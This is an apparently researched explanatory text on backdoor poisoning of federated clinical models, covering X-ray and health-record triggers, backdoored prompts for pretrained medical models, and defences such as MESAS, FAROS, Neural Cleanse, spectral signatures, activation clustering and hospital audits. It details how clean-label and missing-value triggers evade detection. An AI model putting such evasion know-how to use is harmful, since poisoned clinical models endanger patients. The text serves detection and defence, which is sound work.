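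The tests in MESAS also need more sites than many clinical federations have. With ten or fewer values, none can lie more than three standard deviations from their mean, so the usual three-standard-deviation check could never raise an alarm. In a federation of four, the other tests would compare two values with two. When the sites' data are alike, MESAS requires a significance level of 0.0001, which tests on such small groups could hardly ever reach.

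### How much variation MESAS tolerates

Krauß and Dmitrienko also tested participants with different data. They randomly chose which classes each participant held and in what proportions, so some participants had no images of certain classes. The attack used an ordinary square as the trigger and false labels. With no defence, the backdoor succeeded 77.4 per cent of the time. MESAS reduced this to 2.4 per cent, while with the other defences it was between 53 and 90 per cent.

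MESAS was less clearly successful when the attack came in the first round. The model still gave the target answer for 41.6 per cent of triggered images with MESAS, compared with 80.9 per cent without it. But a model built only from honest updates gave that answer 38 per cent of the time, so most of the 41.6 per cent arose because the model was still early in its training, not because of the attack.

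This is good evidence that MESAS can handle different proportions of diseases. It is weaker evidence that MESAS can handle different scanners, because all the photographs came from one collection and participants' photographs differed only in their classes. The experiment also didn't test correct labels together with data that differs between participants, which is the combination a hospital federation needs to know about.

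The server would have to choose the significance level as well. Krauß and Dmitrienko used 0.0001 for identical data and 0.03 for very different data, and call this choice the method's main limitation. Running three tests on each of six measurements in each of 18 layers at a level of 0.03 would produce about ten false alarms per round from honest updates, unless the method corrects for the number of tests. Krauß and Dmitrienko report that MESAS did not slow training when there was no attack, but a federation would need to confirm this on its own data.

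### Newer filters

FAROS, a 2026 defence by Hu and colleagues, is designed to adjust automatically to each round. The server first measures how widely the updates are scattered. If they are close together, it exaggerates their differences by normalising each parameter's change and raising it to a power greater than 1. With a power of 3, a change of 1 stays at 1 while a change of 0.5 shrinks to 0.125, so the largest changes dominate the comparison. The server then finds a core of updates that most resemble each other, averages them, and keeps a fixed number of the updates closest to that average.

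In a simulation with 200 participants, 20 chosen per round, FAROS held three attacks on CIFAR-10 to success rates between 0.5 and 3.4 per cent, according to the paper's results table. The paper's text gives 4.67 per cent for one attack where the table gives 2.67, so the exact figures are uncertain. All three attacks manipulated the update itself. The tests used only small photographs and handwritten digits, with no clean-label attacks or clinical data.

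FAROS may suit hospitals poorly. When updates are widely scattered, it exaggerates the differences between them less, to avoid penalizing honest participants with unusual data. Hospital updates would probably be scattered in most rounds, so the filter would be least sensitive where a clean-label backdoor is already faint. FAROS also keeps a fixed number of updates, so it would exclude some hospitals even in rounds when nobody is attacking.

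*SABRE-FL* (Khan, Chandio and Anwar, 2025) describes a filter for federations that freeze a large pretrained model and let sites adjust only a prompt, a short list of numbers that steers the model. A detector is trained in advance on unrelated images to recognise how a poisoned prompt shifts the model's internal representations, so the server needs no patient data to use it. The filter may become relevant as hospitals adopt large pretrained models, but it was tested on general image collections, against attackers who used false labels and made up a quarter of the participants.

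BackdoorIndicator, which Li and Dai proposed in 2024, tests each returned model. Before a round, the server trains the shared model to assign arbitrary labels to images unrelated to the task. Honest training tends to erase this behavior, but training that plants a backdoor with the same target label tends to preserve it. The server therefore flags any returned model that still assigns those labels. A clean-label trigger usually has a weaker effect on training, so it might preserve the behavior less. A hospital federation would also have to confirm that the behavior was gone before using the model on patients.

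None of this evidence comes from a clinical test. Abad and colleagues found that over 73 per cent of the backdoor defences they reviewed had been evaluated on CIFAR-10 or on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. When they repeated some of the tests with harder images and stealthier attacks, the defences did substantially worse. Krauß and Dmitrienko tested nine older defences and found that attackers who control their own updates could evade all of them.

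### Searching the combined model for a trigger

The server can also ignore the updates and search the combined model for a trigger, much as participants in ARGUS search their neighbours' models. This is called trigger reconstruction, and its best-known version is Neural Cleanse, from 2019. For each class *c*, the search looks for the smallest change that sends all the test images to that class:

$$\min_{m,\,\delta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\Big(f\big((1-m)\odot x_i + m\odot\delta\big),\,c\Big) + \lambda\,\lVert m\rVert_1$$

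Here *x_i* is one of *n* images, *f* is the model and *L* is the cross-entropy error. The mask *m* has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, which sets how much the pattern *δ* replaces the original image there. The symbol ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The last term penalizes large changes by adding up the mask values, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose the model sorts brain scans into four classes, and the search finds masks of 900, 850, 1,000 and 40 pixels. The class with the 40-pixel mask is suspicious because such a small change is enough to make the model choose it. The server can then give the pattern to the hospitals for a trigger-insertion test. A model with two classes is harder to judge because two mask sizes are too few to identify an outlier. The server would have to compare them with the sizes found in models without a backdoor for the same task.

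A sound medical model can have a small trigger for some answers. A model that detects lung nodules should output "nodule" when someone adds a small nodule-like spot to a healthy film. A small mask that changes the output to "normal" is more worrying, because no single addition in one place should make every diseased chest look healthy.

The search works best when the trigger is compact. If the trigger is a faint pattern over the whole image, the mask must cover the whole image and won't be unusually small. The search could instead look for faint changes, but networks without a backdoor often respond to those too. Averaging may offer some protection against faint triggers. In a test by Krauß and Dmitrienko, a faint noise pattern worked about 97 per cent of the time in the nine attackers' own models but only 3.6 per cent after one round of averaging. An attacker who contributes every round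 might do better, and these attackers used false labels, which a clean-label attacker does not.

Trigger reconstruction may return a clinically natural feature, such as a chest drain in an image or a missing blood test in a health record. The server then cannot tell whether an attacker planted the trigger or the model learned a natural shortcut, because it has no patient records to check. Reconstruction can give the hospitals candidates to investigate, but finding none is weak evidence that a model is safe.

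### What secure aggregation hides

Secure aggregation protects patients' privacy but rules out every method that compares the sites' updates, which includes most of the methods described above. If three hospitals change a parameter by 0.01, 0.02 and 0.30, the server receives only the sum, 0.33, the same total it would receive if each had sent 0.11. It cannot find the median, drop the largest value or calculate the cosine distances that FLAME and FLTrust rely on. Trigger reconstruction still works, because it needs only the combined model.

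An insider who can change only the data can't alter the hospital's training program, so that program could still clip the update before masking it. This would let the federation limit the update's length without revealing the update to the server. But clipping barely restrains an update of ordinary length, and comparing hospitals requires their unmasked updates.

Trusted hardware partly solves this problem. Some processors have a protected area whose contents even the computer's owner cannot read. Software there could unmask and compare the updates, then release only the filtered average. Krauß and Dmitrienko cite another filter that already has a version working this way, and they see only technical obstacles to running MESAS in such an area, though it would run more slowly. MESAS took about 24 seconds a round on ordinary hardware, so a hospital network could tolerate some delay. The hospitals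 would have to trust the hardware's maker, and the filter would still misjudge an unusual hospital. Hu and colleagues leave combining FAROS with encryption to future work.

### Separate models that vote

A federation can also limit the damage without trying to detect the attacker. It divides the sites into groups, trains a separate model in each, and lets the models vote on every case. A malicious site belongs to one group and can corrupt only that group's vote.

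Voting gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on how the attack works or whether the labels are correct. In the worst case, each malicious site takes one vote from the right answer and gives it to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two. With *m* malicious sites, the right answer is therefore sure to win if its lead without the attack is more than 2*m* votes. If 20 models would vote 14 to 6 for the right answer, three malicious sites could reduce the result to 11 to 9, but the right answer would still win. For a backdoor, the federation should count the votes on films with the mark, because the mark itself may confuse some honest models.

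*CARVY-FL* (Nakada, Nakamura and colleagues, 2026) improves how the groups are formed. If sites with similar data are grouped together, their model may be trained without examples of some classes. The server therefore collects one short update from every site, uses the updates to estimate which sites have similar data, and spreads those sites across the groups.

The test used 100 simulated participants, each with only two of the ten classes. With 50 handwritten digits per participant, the method could guarantee accuracy above 80 per cent with up to five malicious participants, compared with two when the groups were random. When all participants trained a single shared model, one to three malicious participants achieved an attack success rate of nearly 100 per cent. Those attackers used false labels and enlarged their updates, so their attack was much stronger than a clean-label attack by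 an insider. The vote failed more often once attackers had reached half the groups.

Secure aggregation can run separately inside each group when groups are random. CARVY-FL's own grouping step is incompatible with secure aggregation because the server must see each site's short update. Hospitals could avoid revealing these updates by forming groups from what they already know about each other's patients and equipment.

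The larger drawback is that each model learns from fewer patients. Nakada and colleagues had to train and run 20 models, each based on five participants. Nine hospitals could form three groups of three, but each model would then learn from only a third of the hospitals and so from fewer cases of rare conditions, which are a main reason for hospitals to train together. A malicious hospital would also have a third of the weight in its group instead of a ninth overall, making that group's model easier to corrupt. Only unanimous answers would be safe, because one changed vote can reverse a 2 to 1 result. Four centres could form two pairs, but a single attacker could then turn a correct 2 to 0 vote into a tie. The tie would alert a radiologist to look again but would not show which model was wrong.

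## Auditing the images at each hospital

The server never sees a training image, but each hospital can examine its own. In a useful audit, the auditor first compares every training image with its original, then has radiologists reread a sample. Next, the auditor uses a trained model to find unusual images within each class, and finally looks for features that predict the label at this hospital but not at others. This assumes that the auditor is not the insider.

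Suppose a hospital contributes 20,000 correctly labelled chest X-rays, half of them normal, and an insider has put a small mark on 250 of the normal ones. The marked X-rays make up 1.25 per cent of the hospital's data and 2.5 per cent of its normal X-rays.

### Comparing each image with its original

Hospitals keep original X-rays in an image archive, usually as DICOM files, the standard format for medical images. The training set consists of processed copies. If the insider altered only the copies, comparing them with the originals will expose every altered copy, however faint the mark. To match each anonymised copy to its original, the auditor needs a key linking the two, so the hospital needs to keep that key.

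The quickest comparison uses a hash, a short code computed from a file's contents that changes completely if even one pixel changes. The hospital's software crops and resizes each original to make the training copy, so their hashes differ. The auditor therefore runs the originals through the same documented processing, with the same software version, and compares the hashes of the results with those of the training copies. A computer can do this for all 20,000 films without supervision.

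If two hashes differ, the auditor can subtract one image from the other. A newer software version may round some pixels differently, which typically changes pixels across the film by a single grey level. A visible mark changes a few neighbouring pixels by much more. An invisible trigger may also stand out from rounding errors. In *BAPLE++*, Khan, Nawaz and colleagues (2026) changed each pixel of medical images by up to eight of 255 grey levels, using noise they describe as imperceptible. Image compression can cause changes of that size too, so the auditor has to reproduce the compression settings exactly.

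An insider who can write to the archive might also alter the original. Backups help if they predate the change. The DICOM format also allows a machine or archive to attach a digital signature, which no longer matches if someone changes the signed part of the file. But a signature only reveals changes made after signing, so it is most useful if the X-ray machine signs each image when it is taken. A hospital whose equipment never did this can't add that protection to images it already has.

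Access logs may show who replaced image files and when. If one account replaced 250 healthy patients' images in a single night, months after radiologists had reported on them, the hospital should investigate. An administrator may be able to edit the logs, so the hospital should store a copy where that administrator can't access it.

The auditor should also check which films are missing from the training set. If films that show both disease and a certain marking are left out, the marking will predict "normal" even though nobody has altered an image. The hospital can list every examination that met the federation's criteria and look for a reason for each omission.

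None of these comparisons can detect a mark that was present when the X-ray was taken. If a technician placed a metal letter beside the patient, the letter will appear in the original, the backup and the signed file.

### Rereading a sample

A reader has a chance of finding such a mark, because it makes no difference to the reader when it got there. The number of films to reread depends on how many carry the mark and how often a reader notices it. For a 95 per cent chance of noticing at least one, the hospital needs a random sample of about

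$$n \approx \frac{3}{r\,d}$$

films, where *r* is the share of films with the mark and *d* is the chance that the reader notices the mark on a film that has it. This is the rule of three again, applied to finding a mark instead of a failure.

If *r* is 1.25 per cent and the reader notices every mark, 240 films are enough. If the reader notices only one mark in ten, the hospital needs 2,400 films, and reading time rises from four hours to 40 at a minute per film. If the reader checks only whether the labels are right, *d* is zero and no sample is large enough.

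This step can miss a smaller attack entirely. If the insider had marked only 25 films, a reader who noticed one mark in ten would have a 7 per cent chance of missing them all, even after rereading the whole set.

The hospital can estimate *d* by slipping films with known marks into the reading list, but the estimate will be rough. If a reader notices five of 50 marks, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 22 per cent, so the required sample could be anywhere from about 1,100 to 7,300 films. The test marks may also be easier to see than the attacker's.

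A single mark rarely looks suspicious, so the hospital should ask readers to record the shape and position of everything on the film that isn't part of the patient, and then compare these records with the labels. In a sample of 240 films, about three would have the insider's mark, and all three would be normal. This is weak evidence, because half of all films are normal and any three would all be normal one time in eight. With ten marked films, the chance would be about one in a thousand, but getting ten takes roughly 800 films, and readers would have to record the mark every time.

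### Finding unusual images within a class

Software can examine every film, including those with marks too faint for a reader to see. The usual methods use a trained network's representation of each image, a list of numbers that one of its later layers computes. If the network has learned to respond to a mark, the numbers for marked films may differ from those for other films with the same label. The hospital should use a network trained only on its own data, because averaging with other hospitals' models may weaken that response.

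Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, proposed the following procedure.

1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. Take all the images with one label, compute their representations, and subtract the average from each.
3. Find the direction in which the results vary most.
4. Score each image by how far it lies from the average along that direction.
5. Remove the images with the highest scores, do the same for every other label, and train a new network on the rest.

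The score for image *i* is

$$\tau_i = \big((r_i - \bar r)\cdot v\big)^2$$

Here *r_i* is the image's representation, *r̄* is the average for that label, and *v* is the main direction of variation. Suppose that along this direction ordinary normal films lie near 0 and marked ones near 10. With 250 marked films out of 10,000, the average is 0.25. An ordinary film then scores about 0.06 and a marked one about 95, so the marked films rank at the top of the list.

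*SCRUB-FL* (2026), a defence for federated learning, includes a version that flags images far above the average without squaring the distance. The direction's sign is arbitrary, so the marked films could equally fall far below the average. An auditor using that version should check both ends.

Tran and his co-authors also proved that the method is guaranteed to work if the averages of the marked and unmarked films are at least √(6/*ε*) times *σ* apart, where *ε* is the marked films' share of the class and *σ* is an upper bound on the spread within each group in any direction. For a share of 2.5 per cent, that is more than 15 times *σ*. The method can succeed with a smaller gap, but the guarantee requires a larger gap when the share of marked films is smaller.

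In experiments on CIFAR-10 photographs, Tran and colleagues poisoned 5 or 10 per cent of one class with falsely labelled images. Removing the highest-scoring images usually eliminated nearly all the poisoned ones. In the worst of the main runs, 57 of 250 poisoned images remained, but the retrained network gave the target answer for only 2 per cent of triggered images, compared with 1.2 per cent for a network trained on clean data. The method failed when they applied it directly to the pixels, so it needs a network that has learned to pick out the trigger.

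A hospital should inspect the highest-scoring images instead of deleting them. The procedure removes one and a half times as many images from every label as the defender thinks could be poisoned. If the hospital allowed for 250 poisoned images, it would discard 375 normal films and 375 diseased ones, and in this example none of the diseased films are poisoned. The films that differ most from the rest of their class may well show rare conditions.

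### Splitting each class in two

Activation clustering starts from the same kind of representation but sorts the images into groups. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) take the output of the network's last hidden layer for each image in a class, compress it to ten numbers, and divide the images into two clusters with the k-means algorithm. If the class contains poisoned images, one cluster should hold nearly all of them.

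The algorithm always returns two clusters, whether or not anything is wrong, so the auditor has to judge the result. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues suggest several ways to do it:

- Compare the sizes. Clean classes split fairly evenly, 70 to 30 at the most lopsided, while a class with 15 per cent poison usually split 85 to 15.
- Measure how well separated the clusters are, using a number called the silhouette score. Clean classes scored 0.11 or less and most poisoned ones at least 0.13, but two poisoned classes scored only 0.10 and 0.09.
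- Train a new network without the suspect cluster and ask it to classify the images in that cluster. If it gives most of them a different label from the recorded one, they are probably poisoned.
- Look at the average of all the images in each cluster.

Retraining worked best in their tests. When the poisoned examples had false labels, the whole method sorted 99.97 per cent of handwritten digits correctly with a tenth of each class poisoned, and it made no mistakes on traffic signs or film reviews. It also worked on mixed classes, such as one that merged sevens, eights and nines.

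### A test on chest X-rays

In *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, Tamang (2026) combined the two methods and tried them on the CIFAR-10 photographs and on 4,708 training X-rays of normal chests or pneumonia, each only 28 by 28 pixels. The trigger was a 3-by-3-pixel white square near the bottom right corner. Tamang added it to images from other classes and changed their labels to the target class, so the poisoned X-rays showed pneumonia but were labeled "normal".

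The combined score gives equal weight to an image's spectral rank within its class and to whether clustering flagged it. Clustering flags the smaller of the two clusters only if that cluster holds at most 35 per cent of the class. The table shows averages over five runs. The AUC measures how reliably a score ranks poisoned images above clean ones.

| Images | Share poisoned | Attack success rate | Spectral AUC | Poisoned images flagged by clustering | Combined AUC |
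|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 1% | 98.9% | 0.986 | 99.6% | 1.000 |
| Chest X-rays | 5% | 99.9% | 0.940 | 99.8% | 0.999 |
| Chest X-rays | 10% | 100% | 0.894 | 99.5% | 0.996 |
| Photographs | 1% | 91.7% | 0.934 | 91.6% | 0.968 |
| Photographs | 5% | 96.5% | 0.811 | 96.0% | 0.963 |
| Photographs | 10% | 97.2% | 0.545 | 0% | 0.545 |

Clustering raised no false alarms on clean X-rays in any run. On clean photographs, it raised none in three runs but flagged 3.5 and 3.0 per cent of all images in the other two, and Tamang could not explain why. If results varied this much at a hospital with 20,000 clean images, it would have either none to investigate or at least 600, depending on the random numbers used in training.

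The spectral figures for X-rays probably fall because Tamang ranks images within each class, not because the method gets worse. This ranking puts the top films of the untouched pneumonia class as high as the poisoned ones. Even if every poisoned film outranked every clean film with the same label, the AUC at 5 per cent would be only about 0.94, which is the reported value.

Both methods failed on photographs at 10 per cent poisoning, when half of the images with the target label were poisoned. Clustering could not flag a group that large because of its 35 per cent limit. Tamang does not explain why the spectral method failed, but the likely reason is that it scores each image by its squared distance from the class average. If ordinary images lie near 0, poisoned ones near 10, and each group is half of the class, the average is about 5 and both groups score about 25. If an insider marks only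 2.5 per cent of a class, the groups are far too unequal for this to happen.

The study also tested a stricter rule, which treats an image as suspicious only if clustering flags it and its spectral rank is in the top tenth of its class. In the one X-ray run for which Tamang gives figures, this rule found 145 of 235 poisoned films, while clustering alone found all of them, and neither flagged a clean film. The stricter rule could flag only about 145 films, because that was a tenth of the class. An auditor who sets a fixed cut-off should check that it can flag as many images as the attack they are worried about would poison.

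### What happens when the labels are correct

The poisoned images in all three experiments were mislabeled, and there are good reasons to doubt that the methods would work as well on correctly labeled ones. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues explain that clustering works because a poisoned image still resembles the class it came from. The network processes a pneumonia film labeled "normal" much like other pneumonia films, which makes it easy to separate from healthy chests. A marked film of a healthy chest lacks this difference because it came from the normal class. Tran and colleagues also attribute their signal to the backdoor changing an image's label.

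Retraining without the suspect cluster would mislead the auditor, although it was the best way to judge a cluster in the 2018 tests. The new network would classify the 250 marked films as normal because they show healthy chests. That matches their recorded label, so the films would pass the test.

If the marked films formed a cluster, the other ways of judging a cluster would still make sense. The average image might even be more useful than before, because averaging 250 chest films blurs the ribs and lungs but keeps a mark sharp if it is always in the same place.

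Whether poisoned images would form a cluster depends on how strongly the network relies on the mark. It relies weakly on a simple mark with correct labels and strongly on the marks used in more refined clean-label attacks. These screens may therefore work best against the most effective attacks and miss the weak ones, though none of these studies tested this. The subtlety of the mark also matters. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports that poisoned and clean CIFAR-10 images do not separate well when the mark is a single pixel.

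The same overview mentions a defence against attacks that use correctly labelled images. It compares each training image with its nearest neighbours in the network's representation. The defence targets attacks that place an image of one class among images of another, where its label differs from its neighbours' labels. The neighbours of a marked healthy chest image are other healthy chest images, so the defence would not detect it.

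A hospital can test how well a screen works on its own films by adding a known mark to some films in a copy of the data, leaving the labels unchanged, and checking whether the screen ranks the marked films highly. The copy must never enter the federation. Without this test, a clean result from either method is weak evidence against a clean-label attack.

Even when the screen picks out a group, it may be a natural one. The main variation among normal films could easily be between those taken with the patient standing and those taken with the patient in bed.

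### Features that predict the label at only one hospital

The methods described so far look for unusual images. An auditor can also look directly for the feature that makes a clean-label attack work, which is correlated with one label at the audited hospital but not at others.

Counting is enough for features that the hospital can name. The auditor lists the markings that readers recorded, the machines named in the DICOM files and anything else that software can extract, then counts how many films with each feature are normal. Other hospitals do the same and send only their counts. If all 250 films with a small cross are normal at the audited hospital, but only 21 of the 40 films with the cross at nine other hospitals are normal, the cross has no general connection with health. If no other hospital has films with the cross, this comparison is impossible, but the cross deserves more attention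 because no films from other hospitals would train the shared model to ignore it.

To find features that nobody has named, the auditor can blank out the lungs and train a small model to predict the label from what remains. A rare mark would barely raise the model's overall AUC, which would be about 0.51 if the model recognised all 250 marked films and guessed on the rest. The auditor should therefore look at the films on which the model is most confident, which should include the marked ones. They will also include films with innocent clues at the edges, such as a bed frame or a drip stand, so the auditor needs the other hospitals' counts for comparison. This method can't find a mark that lies over the lungs.

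Each candidate then goes into a trigger-insertion test at an honest hospital.

### Maps of what the model looked at

A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that most influenced the model's answer. If it highlights a letter in the corner instead of the lungs, the auditor has found a possible backdoor trigger. Radiology researchers use these maps widely, and two studies have tried them on backdoored chest X-ray models.

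Nwadike, Miyawaki and colleagues (2021), in *Explainability Matters*, used a public collection of 112,120 X-rays with labels for 14 diseases. They put a few black pixels on 40 per cent of the training images and changed the labels of those images. With a three-by-three-pixel trigger, the backdoor worked almost every time, and the model's AUC on clean images stayed near 0.85. They then made maps with Grad-CAM, a common method that works from one layer of the network. For an X-ray with the trigger in the middle, the bright area moved from the lungs towards the breastbone, where the trigger was. The shift was more precise when they used a middle layer instead of the last one. They attributed this to earlier layers detecting simple features such as small marks.

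That is encouraging, but Nwadike and colleagues illustrate it with a single film and give no detection rate. They also do not examine triggers placed in areas that a radiologist would expect the model to use.

Sun, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Improving explainable AI with patch perturbation-based evaluation pipeline*, measured how often such maps are right. They trained a network on X-rays from a collection of 21,165, sorted into normal, COVID-19, lung opacity and viral pneumonia, and planted 11 triggers by poisoning a tenth of the training data with changed labels. They then compared seven kinds of map with the known position of the trigger. The table gives the overlap for four kinds of map, which is the area shared by the map and the trigger divided by the total area they cover, so 1 is a perfect match. All of these triggers were 20 pixels wide on X-rays 299 pixels wide.

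| Method | Square in a corner | Circle in a corner | Square in the centre | Circle in a random place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 0.53 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| LIME | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.71 | Under 0.01 |
| Occlusion | 0.22 | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Grad-CAM, the fastest of the seven methods, was nearly useless for small marks in a corner, which is where X-ray markings usually are. LIME, which switches patches of the image on and off to see how the model's output changes, did well except when the circle's position varied. No method was best in every test, so an auditor should use at least two that work differently. Guided backpropagation, which traces the output back to individual pixels, would be a sensible first choice for small marks.

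Sun and colleagues also restored the original pixels wherever a map was bright and checked whether the model returned to its original answer. An auditor can't use this check on the training films of a clean-label attack, because the model would correctly call a healthy chest normal even without the mark. The auditor should instead copy the bright area onto films of diseased chests, which turns the check into a trigger-insertion test.

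Correct labels may also make the maps less clear. In both studies, only the trigger could explain the model's answer on a triggered image. When a marked film shows a healthy chest, the lungs also explain why the model would call it healthy.

### Backdoors that arrive with a pretrained model

An audit of a hospital's training images can't find a backdoor that someone planted elsewhere. Many hospitals now start from a medical model that another organisation pretrained, and some keep it frozen and train only a prompt. The pretrained model could carry a backdoor before the hospital uses any of its own images.

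Khan, Nawaz and colleagues left four pretrained medical models unchanged and planted the backdoor while learning a prompt from 32 images per class, 5 per cent of them poisoned with false labels. The trigger combined faint noise with a small patch. The attack's success rate ranged from 82 to 100 per cent across six sets of X-rays and tissue images. They assume an attacker who offers prompts as a service or posts them in a public repository. Their results therefore provide no evidence about tampering with the pretrained model itself, although a hospital that downloaded a tampered model would face the same difficulty in auditing, because the poisoned images would be in somebody else's archive.

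A backdoored prompt made for one model can also work on another. An attack using a prompt and trigger made for MedCLIP had a success rate on BioMedCLIP within ten percentage points of an attack made for BioMedCLIP itself. The attack weakened considerably when transferred from BioMedCLIP to MedCLIP.

The triggered images did not form their own cluster, so Khan, Nawaz and colleagues warn that methods that cluster image features may work less well against this kind of attack. Their proposed repair learns a new prompt from a small clean dataset while pushing it away from the suspect prompt. For MedCLIP on COVID-19 X-rays, this cut the attack's success rate from 99.6 to 5.1 per cent. Across all 12 combinations of model and dataset, however, 5 to 67 per cent of triggered images still got the target answer, and the figure was above 30 per cent in nine combinations. Some of these may be ordinary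 errors, but a hospital couldn't rely on the repair without testing it.

The federation should record where every pretrained model and prompt came from and keep the version that training started with. If a trigger-insertion test on the shared model is positive, the auditor can also run it on the starting version, provided that version can already do the task. A positive result there would mean that the hospital's films are not the source of the backdoor.

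### A marker from one clinic

The hardest cases are those in which every image is authentic. Suppose the audit finds a small arrow on 250 films, all of them normal. They all come from an outpatient clinic that does pre-employment exams, and its staff say they put a metal arrow beside the patient to show that the film was taken standing up. The trigger-insertion test is positive, so the model needs repair whatever the cause, but the hospital still needs to know whether the arrows are just a staff habit that should be corrected or the work of an attacker who must be found.

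The auditor first compares the images with the archived originals. If the originals don't have the arrow, someone added it later and the staff's explanation is false. If they do, the auditor can compare the arrows across images. A metal arrow will lie at a slightly different place and angle on each film, whereas 250 arrows that match pixel for pixel must come from software. That software could still be the X-ray machine's own, which the manual or manufacturer can confirm.

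Next, the auditor can check how likely it is that no diseased film would have the arrow by chance. If 2 per cent of the clinic's visitors have a visible lung disease, 250 films with the arrow should include about five diseased ones, and the chance of finding none is only 0.6 per cent. If the figure is 0.5 per cent, the chance is 29 per cent and the absence means very little. The clinic's records from earlier years should show which figure is closer.

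Even the surprising result could have an innocent cause. The clinic may send anyone with a suspicious film to the main hospital for another X-ray, and the federation may keep only each patient's latest film. The first films would still be in the archive, with arrows on them. If the auditor finds them there, the habit is real and the selection rule created the pattern. If the clinic's films of diseased patients have no arrows, even though the same staff took them on the same machine in the same week, the habit does not explain the pattern.

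| What the auditor checks | Suggests a habit | Suggests an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Original films | The arrow is there | The arrow is missing |
| The arrows compared with each other | Position and angle vary | Identical pixels, with no machine that prints them |
| Other films from the clinic | Nearly all standing films have the arrow | Only some do, with no pattern except a healthy chest |
| The clinic's diseased patients | Their films have it too | Their films lack it, or someone removed them by hand |
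| Start date | Matches a delivery of markers or a new member of staff | Shortly before the hospital chose its training films |
| Access logs | One entry, when the film was taken | Later changes to the same films |

An arrow that appears in the training image but not in the original almost proves that someone tampered with the image, but it doesn't show who. A suspicious start date is weak evidence, because clinics often buy new equipment.

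The model's behaviour doesn't belong in the table, because the model would respond to the arrow the same way in either case. Clustering is also unlikely to distinguish the two cases. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) applied it to triggers that work on ordinary models in which nobody has planted anything. Sets that mixed images with and without the triggers overlapped with clean sets in their silhouette scores, and many clean sets looked more suspicious than the mixed ones.

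One version of the attack would pass almost every check. A technician at the clinic could place a real arrow beside patients who look healthy and leave it out for those who are coughing. The originals, logs and arrows would all be in order, and the auditor could not tell from the images whether the technician meant to do it, because a careless habit could produce the same images. The auditor could compare technicians who worked on the same machine, or ask why some patients got the arrow and others didn't. If only one technician's images show the pattern, the auditor has reason to talk to them but hardly enough evidence to accuse them.

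Without waiting for an answer, the hospital can cover the arrow on all its films, or add diseased films that have it, and the federation can retrain the model. The federation should then repeat the trigger-insertion test, because further training on films without the arrow may leave the model's response to it unchanged.

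## Auditing the health records at each hospital

Many clinical models use tables of health records instead of images. Each row describes one patient or hospital stay, and the columns contain facts such as age, diagnosis codes and blood results. A computer can search the table much faster than radiologists can reread X-rays, but an altered record rarely looks odd, so the auditor has to work out what to search for.

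Suppose a hospital contributes 10,000 surgical records to a shared model that predicts complications, and a fifth of the patients had a complication. An insider who wants the model to miss complications makes "no complication" the target class and alters the records of 100 patients who had none.

### What a trigger can be in a record

A trigger in health records could take several forms:

- a pattern of missing measurements, such as no lactate and no albumin result for a patient who had every other routine blood test
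- a rare combination of codes, such as two common but unrelated diagnoses in one patient
- a range of values, such as a blood result that always falls within the same narrow band
- a phrase in a doctor's note

Tampering can be harder to spot in health records than in medical images. A radiologist can point to a mark on a film, but a missing lactate result usually means only that no doctor ordered the test. *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data* (Pleiter, Tajalli and colleagues, 2023) points out that researchers can measure how far an altered image differs from the original, pixel by pixel, but have no agreed measure of how noticeable a change to a table is.

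A trigger can even consist entirely of ordinary values. In one attack, Pleiter and colleagues set each of three columns to its most common value. No untouched record had all three values together, so the combination was distinctive, but an auditor who checked the columns one by one would have found nothing unusual. The backdoor worked almost every time in most of their tests, with at most 3 per cent of the training records altered. *CatBack* (2025) describes an attack, also with false labels, that alters categories as well as numbers. In a hospital, the categories would include diagnosis and drug codes.

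Ordinary care can produce the same patterns as a backdoor trigger. A small clinic may have no machine for measuring lactate, and a night shift may order fewer tests. A patient's record can therefore activate a backdoor by accident, and a pattern that occurs at only one hospital may reflect how that hospital works.

### Missing measurements as a trigger

In *Exploiting Missing Value Patterns for a Backdoor Attack on Machine Learning Models*, Joe, Park and colleagues (2022) planted a backdoor in models that predict whether an intensive-care patient will die in hospital. They used MIMIC-III, a public collection of 61,293 hospital stays at one American medical centre. The models' input for each stay was a table of 17 measurements, such as blood pressure, for each of the first 48 hours. On average, 57 per cent of the table's 816 cells are empty, because staff can't record everything in an emergency.

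Software fills each gap in a patient's record with the last known value or a standard one, and adds a second table, called a mask, that marks which values staff measured. Models often use the mask because it improves their predictions. Joe and colleagues gave some training records a chosen pattern of gaps and reversed their recorded outcomes.

Altering 0.4 per cent of the training data made the simplest of four models give the attacker's answer for 98 per cent of records with a chosen pattern of missing values. An older attack that changed the measurements themselves needed to alter 3 per cent to do as well. Performance on ordinary patients barely changed at low poisoning rates, and the pattern resembled the gaps in untouched records.

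A federation could make the attack much harder by not giving the model the mask, though the model's predictions would probably get worse. The model might still recognise some missing readings by the standard values used to fill them in. In this study, for example, the software entered a diastolic blood pressure of exactly 59 when a patient had no earlier reading.

### What correct labels would change

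The missing-value attack used false labels. To make a model predict survival, Joe and colleagues added the pattern to the records of patients who had died and labelled those patients as survivors. A hospital could find such records by comparing the training table with its register of deaths.

A clean-label attacker would instead add the pattern to the records of patients who really survived, so every label would match the register. Survivors made up 86.5 per cent of the training records, so the attacker would have many to choose from. But as with images, the pattern would be less useful for predicting the labels during training, so the attacker would probably have to alter more records.

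Pleiter and colleagues provide the best estimate of how many more records an attacker must alter when the labels are correct rather than false. Their trigger was a value outside the normal range in a single column. On a set of forest records, the attack on one network needed 37 altered records with false labels and 121 with correct ones. On data about loans and particle physics, correct labels required about twice the poisoning rate. The clean-label attack succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time in most tests, though it did poorly against one network on data with more than two classes.

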